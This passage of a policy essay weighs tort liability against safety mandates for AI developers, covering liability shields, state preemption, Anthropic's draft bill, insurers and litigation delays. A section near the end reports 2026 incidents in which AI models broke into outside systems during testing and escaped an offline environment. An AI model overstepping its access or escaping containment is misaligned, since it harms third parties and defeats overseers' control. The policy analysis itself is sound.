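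A legislature can also weaken liability without abolishing it. Van der Merwe and colleagues point to the long history of "tort reform", in which business groups have pressed for limits on lawsuits. In 1975 California capped pain-and-suffering damages in medical malpractice cases at $250,000. The state passed no law raising the cap until 2022, by which time inflation had removed more than four-fifths of its value. Courts sometimes strike down such caps, as the Illinois Supreme Court did in 2010 under that state's constitution, but a state court could not do this to a federal liability shield.

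The gun law shows that having many courts gives little protection against capture once an industry can win in Congress. It does not show that mandates are safer, because a legislature could repeal a mandate just as easily.

Liability does have one political advantage, which is that tort law already applies to AI developers, whereas a mandate requires new legislation. To escape liability, the industry has to get a bill passed, which is usually harder than blocking a bill to avoid a mandate. In 2025, for example, the House of Representatives voted to stop states enforcing many of their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the measure by 99 votes to 1.

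### Contracts and secret settlements

Companies can weaken liability without legislators' help. A developer's terms of service can limit the damages a customer may claim, or require private arbitration and bar class actions. The terms can also require a business customer to reimburse the developer if a third party sues. A follower with a reimbursement clause would still owe damages to the third party, but it would have less reason to install safeguards because its customer would cover them.

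However, these terms cannot take away the rights of someone who never agreed to them. They weaken liability more for harm to customers, who can at least choose another developer, than for harm to outsiders.

Settlements also affect people outside the case. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that the parties settle the vast majority of viable tort claims before judgment, so courts have few chances to develop the law. Galanter (1974), in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, explained that a company that expects many similar lawsuits can settle the cases likely to set a precedent against it and fight the ones it expects to win. The victim usually has only one case, so it makes sense to take the money.

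If a settlement is secret, other victims may not discover what harmed them. For years before its recall in 2000, Firestone settled lawsuits over tyres whose treads separated at speed, and confidentiality terms helped keep the pattern from the public. The follower in the worked example would skip the safeguards if secret settlements halved the chance that it had to pay later victims. A mandate to report incidents would help, because the follower could not remove that duty by settling with a victim.

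### Who would gain from a shield for AI developers?

A liability shield would be worth the most to rich developers that are not firmly committed to safety, so they have the strongest reason to lobby for one. A wealthy follower that now installs the safeguards only because it fears lawsuits would save $300 million. A leader that would keep its safeguards anyway would save only the $100 million of expected damages, and its rivals could now undercut it by dropping theirs. The follower with $3 billion in assets already skips the safeguards under strict liability, so a shield would save it just $120 million.

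In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed the RISE Act, which would protect developers from many civil lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers make mistakes using their models, provided the developers publish certain documents about how the models work. Responsibility for harm to a patient, for example, would fall mainly on the doctor. The Act would not protect reckless developers. Leaders that already publish such documents would get the protection at almost no extra cost, but followers could also get it cheaply, since writing about a model costs much less than making it safe.

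Bracken (2026) reports in *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* that OpenAI backed an Illinois bill to limit developers' liability for harm from AI. OpenAI came second in the Future of Life Institute's safety index, so support for limiting liability is not confined to followers. It also has far more customers than most followers, so more people might sue it.

The Trump administration, which prefers existing liability law to new safety rules, has publicly refused to support a federal liability shield for AI companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee on September 15, 2026, that the companies were asking for a liability exemption and that Congress should not give them a "blank check". He repeated this on CNBC the following week. Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, quotes him as saying a shield would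 be "good business for them, bad business for the American people".

Bessent seems to have overstated what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had requested. Days earlier, Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for some conversations about safety while companies worked on voluntary standards. The waiver was probably from antitrust law, which restricts what rivals may agree to. It would not stop a third party from suing over an accident. It could help leading and trailing companies agree on safeguards, but they might also agree to do little.

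Bessent also told the committee that the large companies must not achieve regulatory capture, which he said would stop innovation. So he was worried about rules that would be too heavy for companies behind the leaders, as well as a liability shield that would be too generous to everyone.

The administration's measures have put little pressure on the industry. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) describes a September agreement between the White House and leading AI companies that leaves the companies to police themselves. The burden is light for all of them, but the agreement is a doubtful example of industry capture, because Trump was already rejecting new rules while Amodei and Altman were publicly asking for government guardrails.

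金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026) reports, based on an anonymous official's account, that the president's AI task force asked agencies at a White House meeting in November to limit regulatory penalties over cybersecurity incidents for at least the next 12 months. The task force reportedly feared that the threat of penalties was discouraging companies from sharing information. The month before, it had threatened companies that failed to report incidents and repair the harm.

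The proposal has a respectable argument behind it, since a regulator can learn little from incidents that companies hide. Its effect on free-riding would depend on its conditions. A limit for companies that report promptly would reward openness, but an unconditional limit would also protect a follower that had skipped its safeguards and kept quiet. The episode also illustrates an advantage of liability. Agencies can be lenient with developers without a vote in Congress, but they cannot cancel a victim's right to sue under state law.

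### Overriding the states

Congress can replace state laws with a national law that is weaker, or with one that is stronger and simpler, so overriding state laws is not in itself capture. Different parts of the industry also lobby for different policies. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has campaigned for a single national framework, while Anthropic has given $20 million to a group that supports stronger safeguards.

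In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act with four colleagues from both parties. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not laws on how people use or deploy them. A document from Trahan's office described the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as "federalized" and said state attorneys general could still enforce the new national standards.

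The draft would raise some penalties, with developers owing up to $1 million a day, whereas California's law has no explicit daily penalty. At that rate, a follower that violated the law by leaving out the $200 million safeguards would lose money after 200 days. But the duty to publish a safety framework would apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as it does in the states. Smaller followers would therefore remain exempt, and for three years no state could remove the exemption by passing a stricter law on development.

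Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft would turn the current floor on state AI laws into a federal ceiling. His group had already begun an advertising campaign in Trahan's home state. Leaders would gain from a single set of rules, and followers from the pause in state lawmaking. If the states would otherwise have done nothing for three years, the higher penalties would make the draft an improvement.

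In July, Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill based on the draft. Its duties, which include independent audits and incident reports, would vary with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). This makes the rules less likely to overburden followers, but it also demands less from small companies that build dangerous models.

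### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic had meanwhile written its own bill. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) reports that company representatives had been showing the bill privately to members of Congress. Politico published the confidential text on October 16, 2026.

The draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block the model, and no other agency or official could suspend one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The bill would also override state laws on public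 disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

Under the draft, developers could pay the independent evaluators who check their models, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. But the draft has no licensing requirements for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. A follower with poor safeguards gains much more from a lenient auditor than a leader with good safeguards, which would pass a strict audit anyway.

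Critics also said the draft made dangerous models too hard to stop. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would decide every question without deferring to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

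In the worked example, the follower might win such a case. A 4% chance of an accident may not count as "imminent". Even if it did, a court might compare the $1 billion the follower would lose from a blocked release with the $400 million of expected harm, and refuse the order. That comparison would overstate the loss, because the follower could avoid most of it by installing the $200 million safeguards.

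Hashim adds that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what makes a model safe. A captured department would therefore have little to weaken. But only another Act of Congress could improve the rules, and the override would prevent states from filling the gap, so a follower could rely on an outdated rule for years.

Anthropic at first defended the draft bill's contents as "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) reproduces a fuller reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said that Anthropic would rewrite the override to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He agreed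 that the bar for blocking a model must not be so high that the government never uses the power, but argued that courts should guard against its abuse. He also said that the danger thresholds came from California's law and that the draft preserved state common law on liability.

Under the draft, a victim could still sue a follower for damages. But Hashim writes that the draft would prevent state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so they could only make the follower pay after the harm had happened. That is inadequate for harms too large for a company to pay for, which need to be prevented.

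Mowshowitz was not satisfied, and argued that the government should be able to take down a dangerous model before arguing about it in court, since some AI disasters would be irreversible. He also pointed out that an evaluator chosen by the developer might be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

It is unclear whether this was an attempt at capture. Hashim thinks Anthropic put its business interests first, but also describes it as the target of a capricious government. Fear of political abuse would explain why the draft makes it so hard to block a model. Whatever the motive, followers would share the benefits, and those with the weakest safeguards would probably gain most. The draft is therefore closer to a rule that is too light for everyone than to the barrier against competitors that Bessent warned about. Hashim also thinks the draft's provisions on company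 security, escaped models and automated AI research are better than the FRONTIER Act's. Some of these provisions could cost followers money.

### Insurers as captors and counterweights

Insurers could resist capture because they pay when safety rules fail. Trout lists lobbying for stricter regulation among the ways insurers can reduce harm. They can also sue to protect existing rules. In 1981 the Reagan administration cancelled a rule requiring new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. The car industry had fought the rule for years. The insurer State Farm sued, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that the government had not properly justified its decision. Unlike the millions of drivers who would each benefit a little from airbags, State Farm had enough at stake to pay for the case.

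An AI insurer might have a similar interest. Suppose it has charged the follower $400 million to cover the model without safeguards. If a new law then requires the follower to install them, the insurer's expected claims fall to $100 million, and it keeps the $300 million difference for that policy term.

But a liability shield that also covered existing policies would save the insurer $400 million. In the longer run, a complete shield would destroy its business, because developers would have no lawsuits to insure against. A cap on damages would suit it better, since developers would still need policies but the insurer would know the most it could lose. Insurers are therefore more reliable allies in campaigning for required safeguards than in opposing limits on liability.

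Mandatory insurance would give the insurer more power, and so give industry more reason to capture it. Trout would prefer the developers to own the insurer. If the leaders controlled its board, they could demand unnecessary tests from a follower or charge it far more than its risk justified. The follower could not deploy without a policy, so it might have to pay almost the whole $1 billion value of its release or abandon the release. If careless developers controlled the board, they could accept weak safeguards and share the cost of accidents with the careful ones. A legislature could limit both dangers by giving every developer the right to buy cover elsewhere, for example from a pool of outside insurers that set their own prices.

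## How soon each remedy takes effect

A follower may release several models before a new rule changes the follower's conduct. The delay depends on when the rule comes into existence, when a court or regulator applies it to a particular company, and when that company changes its conduct. These events need not happen in that order, since a developer that expects lawsuits may install a filter years before any judgment.

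Negligence law already covers AI developers, but courts take years to apply it. A mandate usually takes years to write, though once in force, one that required approval before deployment would affect a follower's next release.

### From filing to judgment

Federal civil cases that reached trial and ended in the year to September 2025 took a median of 30.7 months from filing, according to U.S. Courts' *Table C-5*. The median was 36.9 months in Northern California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. These figures cover every kind of civil case, but the median was similar, at 30.9 months, for product liability jury trials in state courts in 2005, excluding asbestos cases (Bureau of Justice Statistics, *Tort Bench and Jury Trials*, 2009). Appeals can add to this time, and defendants gave notice of appeal in about a third of the product liability cases they lost.

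Very few cases reach trial. In the federal figures, only 1,462 of 355,243 did. Northern Florida accounts for 148,428 of all the cases, probably because most of a huge dispute over military earplugs was ending there. Without that district, about one case in 140 reached trial.

An AI accident that hurt thousands of people would probably lead to a proceeding like the earplug dispute, in which one federal judge handles the early stages of many similar lawsuits together. Rabiej (2022), in *Duration of Large MDLs*, lists such proceedings with more than 1,000 cases. Those that began between 2007 and 2013 and were essentially over by January 2022 took about 8 to 11 years. Many victims probably received money sooner, since Rabiej counts the time until almost every case had ended. But other proceedings from those years were still open in January 2022, including one from 2011 with 49% of its cases pending.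 The earplug proceeding began in 2019 and led to a $6 billion settlement with the manufacturer, 3M, in August 2023. Advocate's *Multidistrict Litigation (MDL) vs. individual cases* calls this "lightning fast" for such a proceeding.

Lawsuits over social media have moved at a similar pace. Federal judges combined the cases in 2022, according to Crowell & Moring's *California Cases to Watch in 2026*. On March 25, 2026, in a parallel group of state cases, a Los Angeles jury ordered Meta and YouTube to pay millions of dollars to a 20-year-old woman. The verdict could influence thousands of similar lawsuits, according to Huamani and Ortutay's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in a landmark social media addiction trial* (2026).

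In the worked example, an ordinary wait for trial can be long enough to make the follower skip the safeguards. If it discounts the future at 20% a year, a wait of 30.7 months reduces the $300 million of expected liability that the safeguards avoid to about $188 million, which is less than their $200 million cost. A company that discounts at 5% values the avoided liability at $265 million and installs the safeguards, but a nine-year wait would reduce that value to $193 million, and the company would skip them. The real wait is longer than the time from filing to trial, because the accident may happen long after the release and victims need time to sue.

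Courts could offset much of the effect of this delay by adding interest to damages for the period before judgment, as some American states do. With interest at 10%, the follower that discounts at 20% would value damages due in 30.7 months at about $240 million today, enough to make it install the safeguards.

### The first AI lawsuits

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the start-up that runs the chatbot service Character.AI, in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The judge let most of her claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). In January 2026 the company, its two founders and Google agreed to settle. The court then dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement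 or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The defendants also settled four other cases, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died. They allege that ChatGPT isolated him from his family and became his "suicide coach". On January 30, 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered that 13 lawsuits against the company, including theirs, be coordinated. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) lists the main ones. The judge also paused the cases until a trial judge took over (MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026).

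By August 4, nearly a year after the Raines sued, the new judge had approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). In October, lawyers filed four more cases that they expected to join the group. The Raines' lawsuit was therefore still at an early stage after more than a year.

Settling may have been sensible for the families in the Character.AI cases, but it leaves other developers unsure what the law requires. The judge in Garcia's case decided only that her claims could go forward. That ruling does not bind other courts, and the settlement ended any chance of review by an appeals court. This is the usual outcome in mass-harm litigation. Stanford Law School's *Facilitating and Structuring Settlements* cites a finding that more than 90% of cases in large federal mass-injury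 proceedings end in a settlement or a judge's ruling on a motion.

Even basic questions therefore remain open. In a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the claim that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If OpenAI wins, developers may conclude that they face little risk of liability when a user commits a crime.

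A settlement can at least show other companies what an accident might cost. 3M's $6 billion settlement did that for manufacturers, but the terms of the Character.AI settlements were secret, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google, Character.AI Move Toward Settling Teen Harm Lawsuits*. Uncertainty about the cost adds to the effect of delay. A follower that discounts at 5% and expects to wait 30.7 months installs the safeguards only if it thinks it has at least a 76% chance of having to pay, compared with 67% without the wait.

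### Does the date of the judgment matter?

Weil accepts that judges might establish strict liability and larger punitive damages too slowly, so he wants a legislature to do it. He answers the objection about delay by arguing that developers respond to what they expect to pay. If a statute makes the rule clear in advance, they can start taking care before anyone has won a case. Van der Merwe and colleagues partly agree. They put the gap between filing and judgment at "several years or even decades", but note that the prospect of years of litigation can itself frighten a company into being careful.

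Under Weil's reply, much of the delay would occur in the legislature instead of the courts. The European Commission proposed the revised Product Liability Directive in September 2022, more than four years before its rules apply to any product. In the United States, the federal liability proposals of October 2026 came more than two years after Weil called for legislation. Even with a statute, courts would have to decide whether a particular model caused a particular injury, so a follower could still hope to escape liability.

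The reply is least convincing for a start-up that may fail before the court rules. Suppose the follower discounts at only 5% but has a 30% chance of failing within the 30.7 months, for reasons unrelated to the accident, and leaving nothing for the victims. Its discounted expected liability is then about $185 million, and it skips the safeguards. It would install them if its chance of failing were below about 24%. Many start-ups are more likely to fail than that, and their founders may think mostly about what happens if the company succeeds.

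A merger can make liability work better because the start-up's owners bear the expected cost at the sale, years before any judgment. The buyer in a full merger normally takes on the start-up's legal liabilities, so it should pay less for a company with dangerous models. But a buyer can often avoid those liabilities by taking only the parts of the business it wants. In August 2024, two months before Garcia sued, Google hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology without buying the company. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits*, notes that both founders had worked at Google before starting Character.AI.

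Although the founders had left the start-up, the judge kept both men in Garcia's case because they had been personally involved in the product, according to the Tech Justice Law Project, which helped bring the case. The judge also let her pursue a claim that Google knowingly assisted the start-up. If other courts do the same, founders cannot count on avoiding liability by changing jobs, and a start-up's rich partners have a reason to ask about its safeguards. A manager with less personal involvement might still cut safety spending, collect a bonus and leave a successor to deal with the judgment.

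Mandatory insurance would help here, because a start-up that plans to sell itself next year still has to pay this year's premium.

### Writing a mandate and starting it

American agencies can take even longer to write a rule than courts take to decide a case. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets safety rules for most private workplaces in the United States. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found in 2012 that OSHA's significant standards between 1981 and 2010 had taken more than seven years on average. The fastest took 15 months and the slowest 19 years. OSHA is slow partly because it must gather evidence that a rule is necessary and feasible, and because it expects companies to challenge the rule in court.

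An agency can act faster by issuing an emergency rule, but a court may block it. In November 2021, eight weeks after President Biden announced the plan, OSHA issued an emergency rule requiring large employers to have their workers vaccinated against Covid-19 or tested. The Supreme Court blocked the rule ten weeks later.

Legislatures can write duties directly into law, but this can take years. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began more than four years later, on August 2, 2025. Legislators added those duties during negotiations because the original proposal did not include them. The Commission could not fine these developers until August 2, 2026, so for the first year a free-riding developer that ignored the duties risked its reputation but no immediate fine. Developers have until August 2027 to bring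 models that were already on the market when the duties began into compliance.

The Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing most of them to as late as December 2027, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The proposal did not postpone the main duties for general-purpose models. Postponements reward companies that wait, because a leader that prepares for the original date pays for compliance while its rivals save the money. Followers that have seen one deadline move may bet that the next will move too.

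California acted faster. After the governor vetoed a stricter bill in September 2024, legislators introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but its requirements do not take effect until January 1, 2027. These laws probably passed faster because they require less. Developers mostly have to publish plans that many leading companies had already written, so legislators did not have to agree on what makes a model safe.

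A regulator then needs time to punish anyone who disobeys. The European Commission also enforces the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms. It opened its first formal investigation under that law, into the social network X, in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later. A follower that discounts at 20% a year would treat a fine delayed by two years as worth about 69% of its face value, so a $200 million penalty would have to rise to $288 million to have the same effect.

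An approval requirement would avoid this delay, but none of the state or EU laws contains one.

### How many models later?

Anthropic released four versions of Claude Opus between May 2025 and February 2026, or about one every three months. The table shows how many releases would occur during each delay at that pace.

| Process | Time | Releases |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, from introduction to taking effect | 12 months | 4 |
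| Garcia's lawsuit, from filing to settlement | 15 months | 5 |
| X's fine, from the start of the investigation | 24 months | 8 |
| Typical federal civil trial, from filing to the end of the case | 31 months | 10 |
| EU duties for general-purpose models, from the AI Act's proposal to their start | 51 months | 17 |
| Average OSHA standard | More than 7 years | 28 or more |
| Large mass-harm proceeding | 8–11 years | 32–44 |

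Delay matters most for a rule about a particular technique. If an agency spent seven years deciding how well a filter must block requests about nerve agents, the filter might be useless by the time the rule took effect. A duty to publish a safety plan, or to take reasonable care, applies to each new model without anyone rewriting it. The American Enterprise Institute favours mandatory transparency partly for this reason. Van der Merwe and colleagues make a similar point about tort law, which lets a court judge each case by what was reasonable at the time.

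But general duties leave more for courts and regulators to settle later. A follower would know right away how to comply with a rule to install a named filter, but if it is told only to be reasonable, it may wait to see what happens to another firm.

### The security incidents of July to October 2026

The incidents of 2026 tested how quickly existing institutions could respond to a new danger. The Hugging Face break-in happened in July. By September 9, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its own models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) analyses these cases. Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout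 by Google's AI* (September 2026).

The official response came mostly in October:

- During the summer, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, began an investigation. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026).
- On August 2, the European Commission gained its power to fine developers of general-purpose models, too late for the duties to carry that threat when the Hugging Face break-in happened.
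- On October 9, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the president's AI task force issued its warning to developers. Eastland quotes it as saying that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would not be tolerated.
- On October 14, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the complaints cite the company's own admissions about the Hugging Face incident, and that Iowa added a separate claim over its testing of autonomous agents.
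- Later in October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026).
- In Congress, senators held a hearing on rogue agents, and members put forward the Hawley–Murphy bill and Representative Trahan's draft CLAIM Act in October.

The FTC and the state attorneys general were able to act within months because they used powers they already had. They did not have to wait for Congress to define a rogue agent or for a victim to decide that a lawsuit was worth its cost. But a subpoena only starts an investigation, and the states' lawsuits must now go through the same slow courts as any other lawsuit.

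The states mainly claim that OpenAI misled the public about how safe its products were. Bernard and Hendrix list much evidence besides the break-in, including harm to children and an unfulfilled pledge to spend more of the company's computing power on safety research. A developer that makes few promises is harder to sue on this theory, so consumer protection law may take effect faster against leaders that advertise their safeguards than against followers that never claimed to have any. Iowa's claim about testing could matter more for free-riding if it holds developers responsible for how they test, whatever they have promised.

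California's new disclosure law was in force throughout these incidents, but it defines incidents so narrowly that it may not have required Anthropic to report its four cases, in which the company found no attempt at concealment. New York's new disclosure law did not yet apply.

A duty that began only at release would not have applied to OpenAI's break-in either, because the break-in happened during internal testing. Amodei afterwards called for government testing before release, but that would have come too late to stop it. A mandate to test for dangerous abilities could make such accidents more common by requiring more developers to run risky tests. California's law requires large developers to plan for risks from internal use, but only for catastrophes far larger than these break-ins.

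A useful mandate would therefore have to apply before dangerous tests begin. Anthropic traced its four incidents to a misconfiguration that connected the models to the internet, so requiring someone outside the testing team to check the connection might have prevented them at little cost. The check might not have stopped OpenAI's models, which escaped from an environment that was supposed to be offline. Liability has an advantage here because it depends on who suffered harm, not on whether the developer had released the model. A developer that expected to pay for a break-in would have a reason to secure its tests now, before a legislature recognized the danger.

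## Using liability and mandates together

Each remedy covers some harms that the other misses, and a legislature can use both. American law does this for most risky activities. A trucking company, for example, must follow safety rules, and it may still owe damages for a crash even if it broke none of them. For AI, the combination is most useful if liability leads some developers to do more than the mandate requires, and least useful if obeying the mandate protects them from lawsuits.

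### A common floor with liability on top

In Shavell's 1984 model of using liability and mandates together, firms differ in how much harm an accident would do. Each firm knows how much harm it could cause, but the regulator knows only how this varies across the industry. The regulator therefore has to set a single minimum level of care, or floor, that every firm must reach before it can operate.

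If a mandated minimum level of care is the only remedy, the regulator does best to set it at the level that suits a firm of average danger. Safer firms then spend too much on care, and more dangerous firms spend too little. Liability makes the more dangerous firms take more care, though still too little if they might escape a lawsuit or could not pay damages in full. When the law uses both remedies, each firm takes the level of care that the mandate requires or that liability makes worthwhile, whichever is greater.

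Suppose the safeguards in the worked example come in two versions. The basic version costs $50 million and lowers the chance of an accident from 4% to 3%. The full version costs $200 million and lowers it to 1%. A rich follower's model could cause $10 billion of harm, and the follower could pay for all of it. A start-up's model, which has fewer users, could cause $6 billion of harm, but the start-up has only $1 billion in assets.

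The rich follower should buy the full package, because upgrading from the basic one costs another $150 million and prevents $200 million of expected harm. The start-up should buy only the basic package, since the same upgrade would prevent only $120 million of expected harm. The table shows the cost to society, which is the cost of the safeguards plus the expected harm that remains.

| Rule | Rich follower | Start-up | Total |
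|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | $400 million | $240 million | $640 million |
| Strict liability alone | $300 million | $240 million | $540 million |
| Basic floor alone | $350 million | $230 million | $580 million |
| Full floor alone | $300 million | $260 million | $560 million |
| Basic floor and strict liability | $300 million | $230 million | $530 million |
| Full floor and strict liability | $300 million | $260 million | $560 million |

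Without liability, the regulator should require the full package. This wastes $30 million at the start-up, but a basic floor would let the rich follower do too little. With strict liability, the rich follower buys the full package anyway, so the regulator can lower the floor to the level that suits the start-up, which would buy nothing without a floor. The best floor is therefore usually lower when firms are also liable.

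Shavell gives a numerical example with many small firms, each of which could do between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. If regulation is the only remedy, the best floor requires every firm to spend at least $86.12 on care. If each firm also faces liability, with $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, the best floor falls to $70. That floor affects only firms that could do less than about $13,000 of harm, because liability makes the others spend more than $70. With $70,000 in assets and a 65% chance of being sued, the best floor is $76. With $60,000 in assets and a 50% chance, the best floor is $86.12 again, because liability is too weak to make any firm spend more than the floor.

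Unlike the firms in that example, AI developers have unequal assets, and the best floor also depends on which developer has the more dangerous model. If the start-up's model could do $10 billion of harm and the rich follower's only $6 billion, a basic floor with strict liability would cost society $580 million and a full floor $560 million, so the regulator should require the full package, just as it would without liability. A legislature should therefore not weaken a mandate merely because developers are also liable, particularly if some poor followers have models as dangerous as the leaders'.

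A floor can also compensate for firms' optimism. In an extension of the model, the regulator knows something about the danger that firms do not. If each accident would do $10,000 more harm than firms expect, the best floor rises from $70 to $81. If each would do $10,000 less harm than they expect, liability already makes firms take more than enough care, and the best floor is zero. A regulator that has tested many companies' AI models might have this kind of knowledge.

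### When nobody knows what courts will require

Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990) argue in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* that relying on negligence alone is inefficient when there is uncertainty, and that adding a minimum safety standard can correct this.

Suppose the rich follower is sure that a court would accept the full package as reasonable care, and thinks there is a 40% chance that a court would call the basic package careless. The basic package costs $50 million, and a 40% chance of liability for $300 million of expected harm brings its expected cost to $170 million. The full package costs $200 million, so the follower buys the basic one. If the follower knew that courts would insist on the full package, the expected cost of the basic one would be $350 million, and it would upgrade. A mandate for the full package removes the uncertainty about the standard,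 so nobody has to wait years for a court to settle it.

Kolstad and colleagues agree with Shavell that the best floor is lower than it would be if regulation were the only remedy. In a comment on their paper, Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) point out that the argument needs an additional, mild assumption, which they supply.

Uncertainty can also make firms too careful. A developer might spend millions on useless tests because they would look good to a jury. A minimum standard can't prevent this, because it defines only how much care is too little, and companies would also need to know how much is enough.

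### Breaking a safety rule and obeying one

When a company breaks a law meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, courts often treat the violation as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence, according to van der Merwe and colleagues. A mandate can therefore make lawsuits more effective. Suppose installing the safeguards would cost a follower $350 million, made up of $200 million for the safeguards and $150 million in lost profit from an early release. The follower thinks it has a 60% chance of being found careless if it leaves them out and causes the accident. Under negligence, installing them saves it an expected $240 million, which isn't enough to justify the cost. If the safeguards are compulsory and the chance rises to 90%, the expected saving is $360 million, slightly more than the cost.

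The link to negligence helps most when a regulator has trouble detecting violations, because an accident gives victims a reason to look for them. It also allows a law with trivial fines to have some effect. But the law must require something that would have prevented the accident. If a follower's only violation was failing to publish a safety plan, a plaintiff would struggle to show that publishing it would have made any difference. The link also does little to change the behaviour of a follower with $3 billion in assets, which saves at most $120 million by being careful.

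Reporting duties can strengthen liability in a different way, by helping victims find out whose model harmed them. If a wealthy follower's chance of having to pay rose from 50% to 70% because of incident reports, the safeguards would save it $210 million under strict liability instead of $150 million, and it would install them.

Unless a legislature has decided otherwise, American courts typically treat compliance with safety regulations as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability. A compliance defence wholly or partly protects a company that has obeyed those regulations. For example, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that federal approval of a medical device can bar patients from suing its manufacturer under state law. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the court declined to give drug makers similar protection against a claim that a label's warnings were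 inadequate.

### The case for a compliance defence

Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) argue in *Litigation and Regulation* that a compliance defence can be worthwhile when mistakes by courts would discourage useful activity. In their model, safe firms gain nothing from extra precautions, while unsafe firms should take them. Courts can see whether a firm took precautions but sometimes misjudge whether it needed to. Firms can also decide not to operate, in which case society loses benefits that the firms cannot charge for.

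Suppose a developer's model has a 1% chance of causing the $10 billion accident whether or not it has the safeguards. Buying them would be a waste, so the developer should owe nothing for leaving them out. But the developer thinks that after an accident, a jury would have a 40% chance of wrongly finding it careless, which makes its expected damages $40 million. If the model would earn only $30 million, the developer will not release it. If the model would also bring other people $200 million of benefits, society loses $130 million, which is the total benefit of $230 million minus the $100 million of expected harm.

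A regulator that examined the model beforehand and found it safe could prevent this loss by ending the developer's liability. But regulators also make mistakes. If the regulator wrongly certified a model with a 4% chance of the accident, the developer would have no reason to install safeguards, and the expected harm would be $400 million. Schwartzstein and Shleifer conclude that certification should end liability only if the activity would be worth having even without the precautions. A model that brought $600 million of benefits would qualify, because its benefits exceed the expected harm. If the benefits were only $230 million, certification should reduce the damages the developer might owe, not eliminate them. Schwartzstein and Shleifer suggest that full protection from liability might suit vaccines but not aeroplanes.

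The argument assumes that the government cannot subsidise the benefits directly, as Weil would prefer. It also leaves out firms that are too poor to pay damages and officials who favour the industry, both of which matter for AI.

### When the floor becomes a ceiling

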